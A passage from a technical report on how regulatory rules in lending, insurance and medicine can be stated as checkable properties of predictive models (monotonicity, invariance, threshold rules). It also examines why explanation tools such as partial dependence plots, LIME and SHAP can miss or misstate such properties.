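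The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, now prohibits this. Its policy notice defines eGFR so that the formulas "must not use a race-based variable". The change took effect on 27 July 2022 (OPTN, *Frequently asked questions about implementation of the requirement for race-neutral eGFR calculations*, 2022).

Like the ban on certain inputs in US credit law, this rule requires invariance, meaning that the output must not change when only race does. Anyone can check this requirement by reading the formula, but meeting it doesn't make the estimate accurate. OPTN (2022) aimed to estimate Black candidates' kidney function more accurately, but its proposal allowed any formula without a race variable. A hospital could therefore comply by using either a formula refitted without race or an old formula with the race multiplier removed.

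Changing the formula did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost, so the network introduced a separate policy for them from January 2023. Transplant programmes had to check their lists, request corrections, notify candidates and confirm to the network that they had done so (*Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, 2024).

The American Kidney Fund's *Removing Race from Kidney Tests Increases Black Patient Transplants* describes a study in which the change was associated with about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients. More than 21,000 people had their waits shortened by an average of just over a year and a half. A proof of invariance could not have identified these patients, because it would have covered only the new formula.

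### Discrimination through decision tools

A broader US rule covers many of the tools that hospitals and health insurers use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210), which include predictive models as well as simpler aids such as flowcharts and formulas.

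The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises the duty as taking steps to identify and mitigate discrimination. More precisely, an organisation must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

The section does not ban these inputs. A hospital may use age to predict whether a patient will die within the year, because age is medically relevant. It would need to know that the model uses age and consider whether this could lead to unfair treatment. A list of the model's inputs is enough to identify it as a tool that uses age. SHAP or a similar method could help show how much age contributes to a prediction, but the hospital would also need to look at what happens to patients of different ages. The rule does not prescribe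 a particular test.

Section 92.210 is still in force in December 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated other provisions of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the vacated provisions, and section 92.210 is not among them. HHS (2026) announced on 1 June that the core protections remained in effect.

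A separate change in July makes the rule's reach less certain. HHS (2026) announced a final rule to end disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The CFPB similarly removed the effects test from its credit rules that month. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), HHS issued the rule without asking for public comment, and it took effect immediately.

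The July rule amends the Title VI regulations, while section 92.210 implements section 1557. But section 1557 builds on Title VI, so it is unclear how far HHS would now use section 92.210 against a tool that disadvantages a racial group without anyone intending it. A hospital must still identify and mitigate risks, and the safest course is to keep testing outcomes by group.

### Sex in European insurance prices

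European Union law has a firmer rule for insurers. Article 5 of Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, prohibits the use of sex from leading to differences in individuals' premiums and benefits. Write *p*(*s*, *x*) for the premium of a person of sex *s*, where *x* stands for everything else that the insurer uses. The rule then requires

*p*(female, *x*) = *p*(male, *x*) for every *x*,

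and the same for benefits.

The directive originally let member states make an exception where sex was a determining factor in the risk and the insurer had relevant and accurate data to show it. Belgium used the exception for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law. On 1 March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled (case C-236/09) that an exception with no time limit conflicted with the goal of equal treatment, and declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012.

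Since then, insurers have not been able to justify charging men and women different prices by showing that one sex costs more to insure. The US age rule for lenders is looser because it still lets them use age when sound statistics support it.

Insurers can obtain invariance by leaving sex out of the pricing model, but men's and women's average premiums may still differ. Suppose a car insurer charges €400 for cars with small engines and €600 for cars with large ones. If 30% of its female customers and 60% of its male customers have large-engine cars, women pay €460 on average and men pay €520. The equation still holds for every customer because the premium doesn't depend on sex.

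The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment allowed insurers to use factors correlated with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. For example, insurers could base prices on engine size even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. This condition is much harder to check than the equation. A tree ensemble could combine occupation, type of car and driving hours in a way that largely reconstructs the customer's sex, and a proof of invariance would still succeed because sex is not an input. The insurer would need evidence that each factor predicts claims among men and among women.

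### What US regulators ask about rating variables

US states regulate insurance prices, and most prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. "Unfairly discriminatory" usually means that people with similar expected costs pay different prices. States also ban or limit the use of particular variables in pricing, and these variables differ by state.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work, published the white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* in 2020. It advises regulators on what to request when a car or home insurer files a model for review. Among other things, they can ask for the source of each variable, its estimated effect on price and how uncertain that estimate is.

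The white paper also suggests that regulators ask for a "rational explanation" of why an increase in each variable should raise or lower the predicted cost. A correlation in the data is not enough, but the insurer isn't expected to prove causation. A regulator may examine a variable more closely if nobody can explain its effect. The advice isn't law, and each state decides how to use it.

This request is close to a monotonicity requirement because it assumes that each variable has a direction. The assumption suits generalised linear models, the standard pricing models for which the NAIC wrote the original advice. In a simple generalised linear model, unlike in a tree ensemble, each numerical input has a single coefficient whose sign gives the direction of its effect for every customer.

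A car insurer's model could have the same structure as the example credit model, with past accidents in place of missed payments. It would then charge some drivers less after a second accident than after the first. The insurer could still sensibly explain that drivers with more past accidents tend to have more in future. That explanation would give a good reason to expect the price to rise with each accident, but it wouldn't show that it does. To find out, a regulator would have to ask for the prices themselves or for a proof of monotonicity.

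California voters approved section 1861.02 of the state's Insurance Code as part of Proposition 103 in 1988. Under it, a driver who qualifies for the good driver discount must pay at least 20% less than they would otherwise have paid for the same coverage. The rule fixes both the direction of the effect and its minimum size for every eligible driver. An insurer can guarantee this by applying the discount after calculating the rest of the price.

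The same section requires insurers to give the most weight to a driver's safety record, then to annual mileage, then to years of driving experience, ahead of any optional factors. This ranks the factors by their importance to prices overall, so a model could follow the ranking and still lower the price for some drivers as their mileage rises.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI systems in all three fields as high-risk. In credit, these are systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. In insurance, they are systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. A medical device that uses AI is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale.

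Articles 13 to 15 set out what the providers of these systems must do:

- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.
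- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions.

None of these articles specifies how an output must respond to an input. Article 15 does require robustness, but describes it as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A lender could provide clear instructions, good accuracy figures and a trained reviewer for the example model, and still refuse an applicant whom it would have approved with one more missed payment. Post-hoc explanations could help the lender meet Articles 13 and 14. A proof of monotonicity could support a claim of robustness, but the act does not require such a proof.

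These obligations do not apply yet. Under the original act, they would have started on 2 August 2026 for credit and insurance systems and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Other rules for these systems already apply, including the capital rules for banks and people's rights to an explanation.

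| Rule | Kind of requirement | Evidence it names |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support guidance, fourth criterion | A clinician can review the basis of each recommendation | Plain-language account of inputs, method, data and validation, with details of the patient |
| FDA controls for glucose monitors | Limits on error, two of them absolute | Clinical study, with 95% confidence bounds for accuracy |
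| FDA controls for insulin controllers | Safe operation, with detailed limits left to the manufacturer | Clinical data, user study, software testing, validated control for every hazard |
| OPTN policy on kidney function | Invariance to race | Formula without a race variable |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination | No particular test |
| Directive 2004/113 after Test-Achats | Premiums and benefits invariant to sex | No particular test |
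| NAIC white paper (advice to regulators) | A sensible direction for each variable | Rational explanation, estimated effects and their uncertainty |
| California Insurance Code, section 1861.02 | Minimum discount for good drivers, and an order of importance among factors | Rates that follow the discount and the order |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Instructions for use, with accuracy figures |

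## Turning a rule into a property that can be checked

California's good driver discount is almost a formula already. Write *p*(good, *z*) for the premium of a driver who qualifies and *p*(other, *z*) for what the same driver would pay without qualifying, where *z* stands for everything else the insurer uses. The minimum discount of 20% then becomes

*p*(good, *z*) ≤ 0.8 × *p*(other, *z*) for every *z*.

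If a property compares two quotes, a regulator can check it on any pair, and a solver can search for a pair that violates it. Neither can check whether a bank's rating criteria are "plausible and intuitive", as the Basel Committee requires, until the bank chooses a property to represent those words, such as monotonicity in missed payments. A supervisor may accept the proof that a model has this property but still reject the property as an interpretation of the requirement.

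Even a precise rule leaves choices open, including which output it covers. In the example model, a second missed payment lowers the score of an applicant with credit use above 90% from 45 points to 40. The lender refuses credit at 42 points or more, so the second missed payment turns a refusal into an approval. If the lender refused only at 50 or more, it would approve everyone in the table, and the decisions would be monotonic even though the points were not. That would matter if the lender also used the points to set interest rates.

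### Six kinds of property

Many behavioural requirements fit one of six forms. In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are single inputs, *z* is all the other inputs, and each formula must hold for every *z* in the input domain. The inequalities in the last two rows can be reversed.

| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual monotonicity | *f*(*a*, *z*) ≤ *f*(*a*′, *z*) whenever *a* ≤ *a*′ | Another missed payment never lowers the risk points |
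| Weak pairwise monotonicity | *f*(*a*, *b* + *c*, *z*) ≤ *f*(*a* + *c*, *b*, *z*) whenever *a* = *b* and *c* > 0 | From equal counts, another recent missed payment adds at least as much risk as another old one |
| Strong pairwise monotonicity | The same inequality for all *a* and *b*, and *c* > 0 | From any counts, another payment 60 days late adds at least as much risk as another 30 days late |
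| Invariance | *f*(*a*, *z*) = *f*(*a*′, *z*) for all *a* and *a*′ | The premium does not change with the customer's sex |
| Threshold rule | If *a* > *t*, then *f*(*a*, *z*) ≤ *k* | If glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the controller commands no extra insulin |
| Compound rule | If *a* > *t* and *b* > *v*, then *f*(*a*, *b*, *z*) ≤ *k* | With two missed payments and credit use above 90%, the lender refuses |

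Pairwise monotonicity compares the effects of two inputs. Chen and Ye say it arises mainly from time and severity, since recent events should often count for more than old ones, and serious events for more than minor ones. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) requires the two inputs to lie in the same space, with a common unit, so a modeller can compare two counts of missed payments, but not a missed payment with a percentage point of credit use.

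The weak form requires fewer comparisons because the strong form can be too strict. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, consider lenders' credit checks on an applicant. One recent check should signal more risk than one old check. It is much less clear that five recent checks are worse than two recent and three old ones, because the fifth recent check may add little and the longer pattern may be worrying in itself. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) makes the same point about university admissions, where a student with strong maths and very weak verbal scores may gain more by improving the verbal score than the maths score.

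For late payments, however, weak pairwise monotonicity can allow a serious fault. Chen and Ye trained an additive credit model that satisfied individual and weak pairwise monotonicity. For a borrower with one payment 30 to 59 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and one over 90 days late, the model's late-payment terms add up to 3.9. If the borrower leaves the first of these unpaid for another month, it moves into the 60-to-89-day group and the total falls to 3.4. Strong pairwise monotonicity rules this out, but the weak form does not apply because the borrower's counts in the 30-to-59-day and 60-to-89-day groups were unequal before that payment was added.

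Wurm warns that a network will fail exact invariance if it is trained on data in which a sensitive input correlates with anything else, though typically by a margin too small to matter. A looser test would require |*f*(*a*, *z*) − *f*(*a*′, *z*)| ≤ *ε* for some small *ε*. But the US ban on race in credit scoring and the EU ban on sex in insurance pricing have no exception for small effects, so firms subject to them should remove the input.

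Threshold and compound rules specify the level of the output, whereas monotonicity constrains only the direction in which it changes. Suppose the example lender decides to refuse anyone with two or more missed payments. The model breaks this rule in all three bands of credit use, with totals of 30, 40 and 40. Raising tree B's final value from 10 to 15 makes the model monotone and lifts the third total to 45, but the other two stay below 42, so the model still accepts those applicants. Kumar found the same problem in an additive model with the right direction imposed on all four inputs. It still broke the groundwater rule, giving a 50.3% chance of sliding with water at 5.003 metres, just past the 5-metre limit.

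The choice of 5 metres also needs to be justified. Earlier research had found that surface damage becomes negligible once groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres, and Kumar chose a cautious figure above that. He then tested the unconstrained model with seven limits from 3 to 6 metres. The model violated the rule at every limit, so this result did not depend on choosing 5 metres.

### The age rule as a formula

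Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, provided that it does not assign a negative value to the age of anyone aged 62 or over. Take a scorecard that gives 5 points for ages 18 to 29, 15 for 30 to 49, 20 for 50 to 61 and 18 for 62 or over, with points counting in the applicant's favour. It fails, because 18 is less than the 20 points of the most favoured younger class. Writing *s*(*k*) for the points of age class *k*, the comparison is

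*s*(*e*) ≥ *s*(*k*) for every class *e* aged 62 or over and every class *k* under 62.

A modeller might be tempted to replace this with something simpler, such as a score that never falls with age or one that ignores age. Either would be enough to pass the comparison, but a card can also pass without them. Splitting the oldest class in two makes this visible:

| 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–61 | 62–74 | 75 or over | Never falls with age | Ignores age | Passes |
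|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 18 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 21 | No | No | Yes |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The card with 25 and 21 points passes even though the score drops at 75, because 21 is still more than 20. A lender that ignored age would also lose the freedom to favour applicants aged 62 or over, which the official comments on the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* expressly allow.

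Passing the comparison is not enough to satisfy the rule. In the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, a value is also negative if it is less favourable to elderly applicants than "the creditor's experience warrants". Suppose a lender's records show that elderly borrowers repay well enough to deserve 25 points. A card that gives them 20 would pass the comparison and still break the rule. Whether a card meets this second condition depends on how people have repaid, so no proof about the model alone can settle it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* makes each lender responsible for validating its system on its own data, and the evidence would have to come from that validation.

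### When age interacts with other inputs

On a scorecard, an age class earns the same points for everyone in it. In a tree ensemble, the value of age can depend on other facts. Suppose a model adds these points for age:

| Age | Homeowner | Renter |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 5 | 5 |
| 30–49 | 15 | 15 |
| 50–61 | 20 | 20 |
| 62 or over | 26 | 16 |

Elderly homeowners get 6 points more than the most favoured younger class, and elderly renters get 4 fewer. Whether the model complies depends on how one reads the rule. On an individual reading, the comparison must hold for every combination of the other inputs:

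*s*(*e*, *z*) ≥ *s*(*a*, *z*) for every *z*, every age *e* of 62 or over and every age *a* under 62.

The model fails because of the renters. On a class reading, only the averages over some mix of applicants have to satisfy the inequality. If 60% of applicants own their homes, the elderly average is 22 points and the model passes. If only 30% do, the average is 19 points and the model fails. The same model could therefore be lawful at one lender and unlawful at another, or become unlawful when the mix of applicants changes.

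The class reading also has to use the same mix for every age. A different model might give homeowners aged 50 to 61 30 points and renters of that age 10, and give elderly people 2 more in each case. If 80% of the younger class own their homes but only 50% of the elderly do, the younger class averages 26 points and the elderly 22, even though age raises every elderly person's score. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, give a similar example and identify it as Simpson's paradox. They also show that equal group averages can hide very unequal treatment of individuals.

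The legal text partly supports both readings. The regulation refers to the age of "an elderly applicant", in the singular, and the official comments require that applicants aged 62 or over be treated "at least as favorably" as younger ones. But the Federal Reserve's definition compares elderly applicants with the most favoured younger "class", and where a lender has a separate scorecard for a narrow range of older ages, the CFPB asks only about elderly applicants "as a class".

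A commentary on the trade website BankersOnline gives the example of a 63-year-old who fails the scorecard for her age group but would have passed the one for younger people. If her scorecard covers a wide range of ages, the official comments now treat the system as not scoring age, so the difference between the two results does not show a violation. The comments do not address a single model in which the value assigned to age varies with other inputs.

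The individual reading is safer for a lender to prove. If the inequality holds for every *z*, it also holds on average over any mix shared by all ages, so one proof covers both readings. But the lender must then give up models like the one in the table, which the class reading might allow.

### Choosing the input domain

The phrase "for every *z*" has a definite meaning only once someone decides which values of *z* count. Kumar set this domain by taking the range of each input in the data, rounding it and leaving out two of the 7,291 sites as outliers. The guarantees hold only within those limits. A lender that sets its domain this way needs a plan for applicants who fall outside it, such as sending them to a loan officer.

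A domain built from separate ranges also includes people who cannot exist, such as a 25-year-old with 40 years of credit history. If history can begin only at 18, the lender can exclude them with the condition

years of history ≤ age − 18.

On the individual reading of the age rule, a solver without this condition could report that a 65-year-old with 40 years of history scores worse than a 25-year-old with the same history, who cannot exist. With the condition, the solver can compare the 65-year-old only with younger people aged 58 to 61.

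When inputs are linked, it may be impossible to change one while all the others stay fixed. Suppose a model uses an applicant's balance, credit limit and credit use, where credit use is the balance divided by the limit. Someone who owes $900 on a $1,000 limit has credit use of 90%. That can't rise to 95% unless the balance or limit changes, so no two real applicants can differ only in credit use.

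Restricting the domain to consistent applicants is worse, because no two of them differ only in credit use. With no pairs to compare, every model passes. A solver would return a valid proof of monotonicity in credit use even for a model that rewarded people for taking on more debt.

The remedy is to state the property in terms of changes that can happen. Writing *B* for the balance and *L* for the limit, one could require

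*f*(*B*, *L*, *B*/*L*) ≤ *f*(*B*′, *L*, *B*′/*L*) whenever *B* ≤ *B*′.

The two versions can disagree. For example, a model might calculate risk points as 50 times credit use (the fraction of the credit limit in use) minus 0.02 for each dollar of balance. If the balance rises while credit use is held fixed, the points fall, so the model fails the check whatever the limit. In practice credit use rises with the balance, and the fault is real only when the limit is above $2,500. With a limit of $1,000, each extra dollar adds 0.05 points through credit use and subtracts 0.02, so risk rises as it should. With a limit of $5,000, each extra dollar adds only 0.01 and subtracts 0.02, so risk wrongly falls.

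A lender should hesitate, however, before excluding rare combinations. One of Kumar's compound rules covered sites with weak shaking more than 2.5 kilometres from an open edge. Only four records in the data fitted that description, and the unconstrained model broke the rule there. In lending, a combination may be rare because of the model itself. Chen and Ye give the example of a score that penalises a borrower more for one payment 30 to 59 days late and one more than 60 days late than for two payments more than 60 days late. Borrowers may learn to avoid the first combination, and later data will then contain too few cases to reveal the fault.

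### When monotonicity is the wrong demand

For some clinical measures, both very low and very high values are dangerous. Suppose the risk of death is 12% for patients with very low glucose, 4% for those in the normal range and 9% for those with very high glucose, and the groups are equally large. If predicted risk must never fall as glucose rises, the predictions with the smallest squared error are 8%, 8% and 9%. This constraint would understate the risk for patients with very low glucose and predict twice the true risk for those in the normal range.

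A more sensible property fixes the direction separately at each end. With limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL, predicted risk must not rise as glucose *g* climbs towards 70, and must not fall as it climbs beyond 180:

*f*(*g*, *z*) ≥ *f*(*g*′, *z*) whenever *g* ≤ *g*′ ≤ 70, and

*f*(*g*, *z*) ≤ *f*(*g*′, *z*) whenever 180 ≤ *g* ≤ *g*′.

The model stays free in between. Clinicians would have to choose the limits, which may differ between groups of patients.

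A dangerous condition can look protective because doctors treat the people who have it more intensively, as happened with asthma in a well-known set of pneumonia records. Whether the model should reproduce this pattern depends on its use. A hospital deciding who needs intensive care wants to know the risk without that care, so it has good reason to require that asthma never lower the predicted risk. If the hospital only wants to forecast deaths under its usual treatment, the lower prediction is correct and the constraint would make the forecast less accurate.

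Credit data have a similar problem. In 2022, Chen and Ye studied datasets in which default rates did not always rise with the number of late payments. They suggest that lenders sell bad accounts to collection agencies, which pursue the debts aggressively. They also suggest that people with a record of default seldom get new credit and so rarely appear in the data, and the few who do may have had other strengths that persuaded a lender. A model trained on this pattern could rate an obviously risky applicant as safe.

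### The case for demanding it anyway

Wang and Gupta defend monotonicity on ethical grounds, arguing that some facts should never count against a person, whatever the patterns in the data, and that a model should not penalise people for good attributes. They call this a deontological rule because it concerns how the model treats each individual, while most statistical measures of fairness compare outcomes between groups.

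Their experiments show how easily ordinary training breaks such a rule. They trained a neural network on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores alone. Among students with a test score of 15, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 more likely to pass than those with 3.5. An additive model trained on Taiwanese credit card data predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind on payments than among those two or three months behind. Only 122 people in its training data were three or more months behind, so the reversal was probably noise.

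A monotone constraint prevents both results, no matter who applies later. Wang and Gupta add that lay people can understand it fairly easily. They concede that it cannot handle inputs without an order, such as addresses, and that other inputs may still carry information about a sensitive one.

The main objection is that a constraint can hide a real pattern. In Wang and Gupta's own example, a large university gives every student a 2.7, and that grade could predict success better than a higher grade from elsewhere. A constrained model would produce a plausible rising curve but underrate those students, and readers couldn't tell why from the curve. Adding the university as an input would address the cause, since higher grades could then predict greater success within each university.

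The constraint is harder to justify in the heart-failure model. In Chen and Ye's unconstrained version, high blood pressure lowered the predicted risk, and they imposed the opposite direction. But a badly weakened heart may be unable to keep blood pressure up, so among people who already have heart failure, higher pressure can be a sign of a stronger heart. The original pattern may therefore have been partly real. The constrained model had a lower error rate, 17.6% against 18.9%, but even across all 299 patients that difference would be only about four people.

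The ethical argument is therefore much stronger for missed payments than for blood pressure. A borrower can fairly complain if the lender penalises them for paying on time, even if the data support the penalty, whereas a patient has no similar claim to a particular prediction and mostly needs it to be right.

Kumar trains the model without constraints, searches for counterexamples, and studies them before deciding what to fix. A lender or hospital that did the same could more easily tell whether each reversal came from noise, past treatment or a missing input. If it imposed the constraint from the start, it would have no counterexamples to study.

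## Checking behaviour with post-hoc explanations

Before a lender uses a solver, it can look for counterexamples with explanation tools it probably already has. The common ones are partial dependence plots, individual conditional expectation plots, LIME and SHAP. All of them run the model on altered inputs, so they give some evidence of how it responds to change. Most then average the results, which can hide a violation.

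### Partial dependence and individual plots

To draw a partial dependence plot for missed payments, a modeller sets everyone in a sample to no missed payments, runs the model and averages the outputs. The modeller then does the same for one missed payment, and for two or more. For the example model, weighting the three bands of credit use by their shares of applicants gives the same averages as in the first section:

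- none: 0.60 × 10 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.05 × 35 = 14.75
- one: 0.60 × 20 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.05 × 45 = 24.75
- two or more: 0.60 × 30 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.05 × 40 = 34

The curve rises at both steps, although the model reverses above 90% credit use. At the second step, the lower two bands add 9.5 points to the average and the highest band subtracts 0.25. The curve therefore rises by 9.25 points instead of 10, and this difference is the only sign of the fault.

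A falling partial dependence curve proves that the model is not monotonically increasing, because an average can fall only if at least one of the outputs in it falls. A rising curve is much weaker evidence, since the output for any particular applicant could still fall.

The same problem affects invariance. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one input raises the output steeply for half the population and lowers it just as steeply for the other half. The average effect is zero, so a partial dependence plot would be flat, and a reader might conclude that the model ignores the input. The paper proposes dividing the input domain into regions where different explanation methods agree, and explaining the model separately in each. If a lender split the example model at 90% credit use, the plot for the upper region would go from 35 to 45 to 40.

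An individual conditional expectation plot shows how the output for one applicant, rather than the average across applicants, changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. For anyone with 95% credit use, the output goes from 35 to 45 to 40 as missed payments increase. The drop from 45 to 40 is a counterexample to the claim that the output never falls as missed payments rise.

These plots would reveal the fault more reliably than the random test in the first section, which missed it about 37% of the time with 100 applicants. That test added only one missed payment to each applicant, whereas an individual plot covers every number of missed payments, so it reveals the fault for any applicant in the top band. Since 5% of applicants are in that band, a set of 100 plots would miss the fault only about 0.6% of the time.

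Still, each plot is a set of tests on one applicant. The plots prove how the model behaves only if they cover every combination of the other inputs. Three plots are enough for the example model, but a model with ten inputs at ten levels each would need a billion plots for each input. For an additive model, one plot per input is enough, but the lender must already know that the model is additive.

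### LIME

To explain one decision, LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation.

The refused applicant has one missed payment and 95% credit use. Suppose, for simplicity, that LIME creates equal numbers of copies of this applicant with no missed payments, one, and two or more (counted as two), leaves credit use unchanged and weights all the copies equally. The model gives these copies 35, 45 and 40 risk points respectively, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 2.5 points per missed payment. LIME's explanation would therefore be that missed payments increase this applicant's risk points, although one more missed payment would reduce them by 5.

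The coefficient depends on which copies LIME uses. If half of them had credit use between 50% and 90%, it would be 6.25. If all of them had 95% credit use and either one or two missed payments, it would be −5. Each number correctly summarises some neighbourhood of the applicant, but only −5 reveals the fault.

A poor fit can be a sign of a problem, as when the line with a slope of 2.5 predicts 40 points for an applicant who got 45. But a measure of fit does not reveal every problem. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after sorting numerical inputs into bins, and found that LIME's goodness of fit stayed nearly constant even where the explanations differed.

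### SHAP

SHAP starts from the average prediction and adds the applicant's facts one at a time. After each step, it averages the model's output over the population, with the facts added so far held at the applicant's values. The change in this average is the contribution of the fact just added. Since the contribution can depend on the order in which facts are added, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

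With two inputs there are only two orders. For the refused applicant, the averages are:

- with no facts known, 18.675
- with only the missed payment known, 24.75
- with only credit use known, 0.7 × 35 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.1 × 40 = 37.5
- with both known, 45

The missed payment contributes 24.75 − 18.675 = 6.075 points if SHAP adds it first and 45 − 37.5 = 7.5 points if SHAP adds it second. The SHAP value is the average of the two, about 6.79. The same calculation for credit use gives 19.54, and the two values add up to the 26.325 points that separate this applicant from the average.

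Repeating this for everyone with credit use above 90% gives:

| Missed payments | Risk points | SHAP value of missed payments | SHAP value of credit use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | −3.21 | 19.54 |
| One | 45 | 6.79 | 19.54 |
| Two or more | 40 | 8.91 | 12.41 |

The SHAP value of missed payments rises throughout, even where the risk points fall, because half of that value comes from the effect of missed payments across the whole population. Going from one missed payment to two raises the population average by 9.25 points and lowers this applicant's total by 5, so the SHAP value rises by (9.25 − 5) ÷ 2 = 2.125. The reduction appears in the SHAP value of credit use, which drops by more than 7 points although credit use has not changed.

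As with partial dependence, a fall in the exact Shapley value would have proved a violation. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* shows that if a model is monotone in an input, raising that input never lowers the input's Shapley value. The proof is for a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with one reference person, but it also works when SHAP averages over a population as described above. In the example, however, the value would fall only if the last cell of the table held fewer than about 36 points.

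SHAP values can also appear to show a violation where there is none. The same paper shows that Shapley values may not respect strong pairwise monotonicity, the rule that a more serious event must count for at least as much as a less serious one. Its example model, which obeys the rule, adds 0.2 to the probability of default for each payment more than two months late and 0.1 for each payment one to two months late, up to a maximum of 0.3.

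Suppose a borrower has six of the more serious late payments and one of the less serious, and we compare them with someone who has none. The Shapley values are 0.25 for the six together and 0.05 for the one, so each of the more serious late payments gets about 0.042, less than the milder one. This happens because two serious late payments are enough to reach the cap, and the other four add nothing.

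The paper recommends integrated gradients for this kind of comparison. This method follows a straight path from the reference person to the borrower and adds up the effect of each input along the way. Here it gives each serious late payment twice the weight of the milder one. But it needs the slope of the model's output, so it does not suit tree ensembles, whose output moves in jumps.

### Reading a direction from an attribution

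A single SHAP value is even harder to use than a series of them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a positive SHAP value for an input does not imply that increasing the input would increase the output, though people often assume it does.

The theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions for one case must add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's attribution must depend only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

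The proof uses the fact that these methods also depend on the model's behaviour far from the case being explained. Suppose a model's output falls as income rises slightly above an applicant's current level. One can leave the model unchanged near that applicant and alter it elsewhere to give income any SHAP value. The same is possible for a model whose output rises with income near the applicant. Two models with opposite responses can therefore have the same SHAP value for income, and any rule for reading the direction from that value must be wrong about one of them. In the worst case, no such rule can beat a random guess.

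The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a large class that includes functions made of straight-line pieces. Neural networks satisfy this assumption, but tree ensembles do not, because their output is constant within each region. For trees, the closest result is Günther and colleagues' in the first section, on what SHAP can reveal about other cases. Both results concern what is possible in principle, and a model trained on real data may behave better than the worst one in its class.

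Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks too. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they used SHAP and LIME to predict whether raising or lowering an input by up to a tenth of its range would produce the higher output, then checked the predictions by running the network on altered copies of the case. In almost all the experiments, SHAP did little better than guessing. LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because it only uses altered copies close to the case.

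They recommend stating the exact question about the model's behaviour, then running the model until the answer is clear. For a model with ten inputs and an output that cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such a movement more than 90% of the time and gives no false alarms. A tree ensemble has no such limit, so a test like this could miss a jump within a narrow range of inputs.

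### Facts that matter and facts that get the credit

A lender might also want to use SHAP to show that an input has no effect. A series of papers by Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and others shows why this is risky. In one of their examples, from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, the model has two yes-or-no inputs and the four combinations are equally likely:

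| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Consider the case in the last row. While the first input is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second input is. The average output is 0.75. It is 1 with only the first input known and 1.25 with only the second known. The SHAP value of the first input is then

½ × [(1 − 0.75) + (1 − 1.25)] = 0,

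and that of the second is

½ × [(1.25 − 0.75) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25.

SHAP can give all the credit for an output to an input that makes no difference in that case, and none to the input that settles it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant input has the largest SHAP value. An input is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that guarantees the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) concludes that SHAP values "should be expected to mislead decision makers".

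One could object that SHAP measures something different. If the first input is unknown, learning that the second is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, so giving the second input credit is reasonable. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, offer a further argument for their definition: changing as few inputs as possible to alter a classifier's output never involves changing an irrelevant one.

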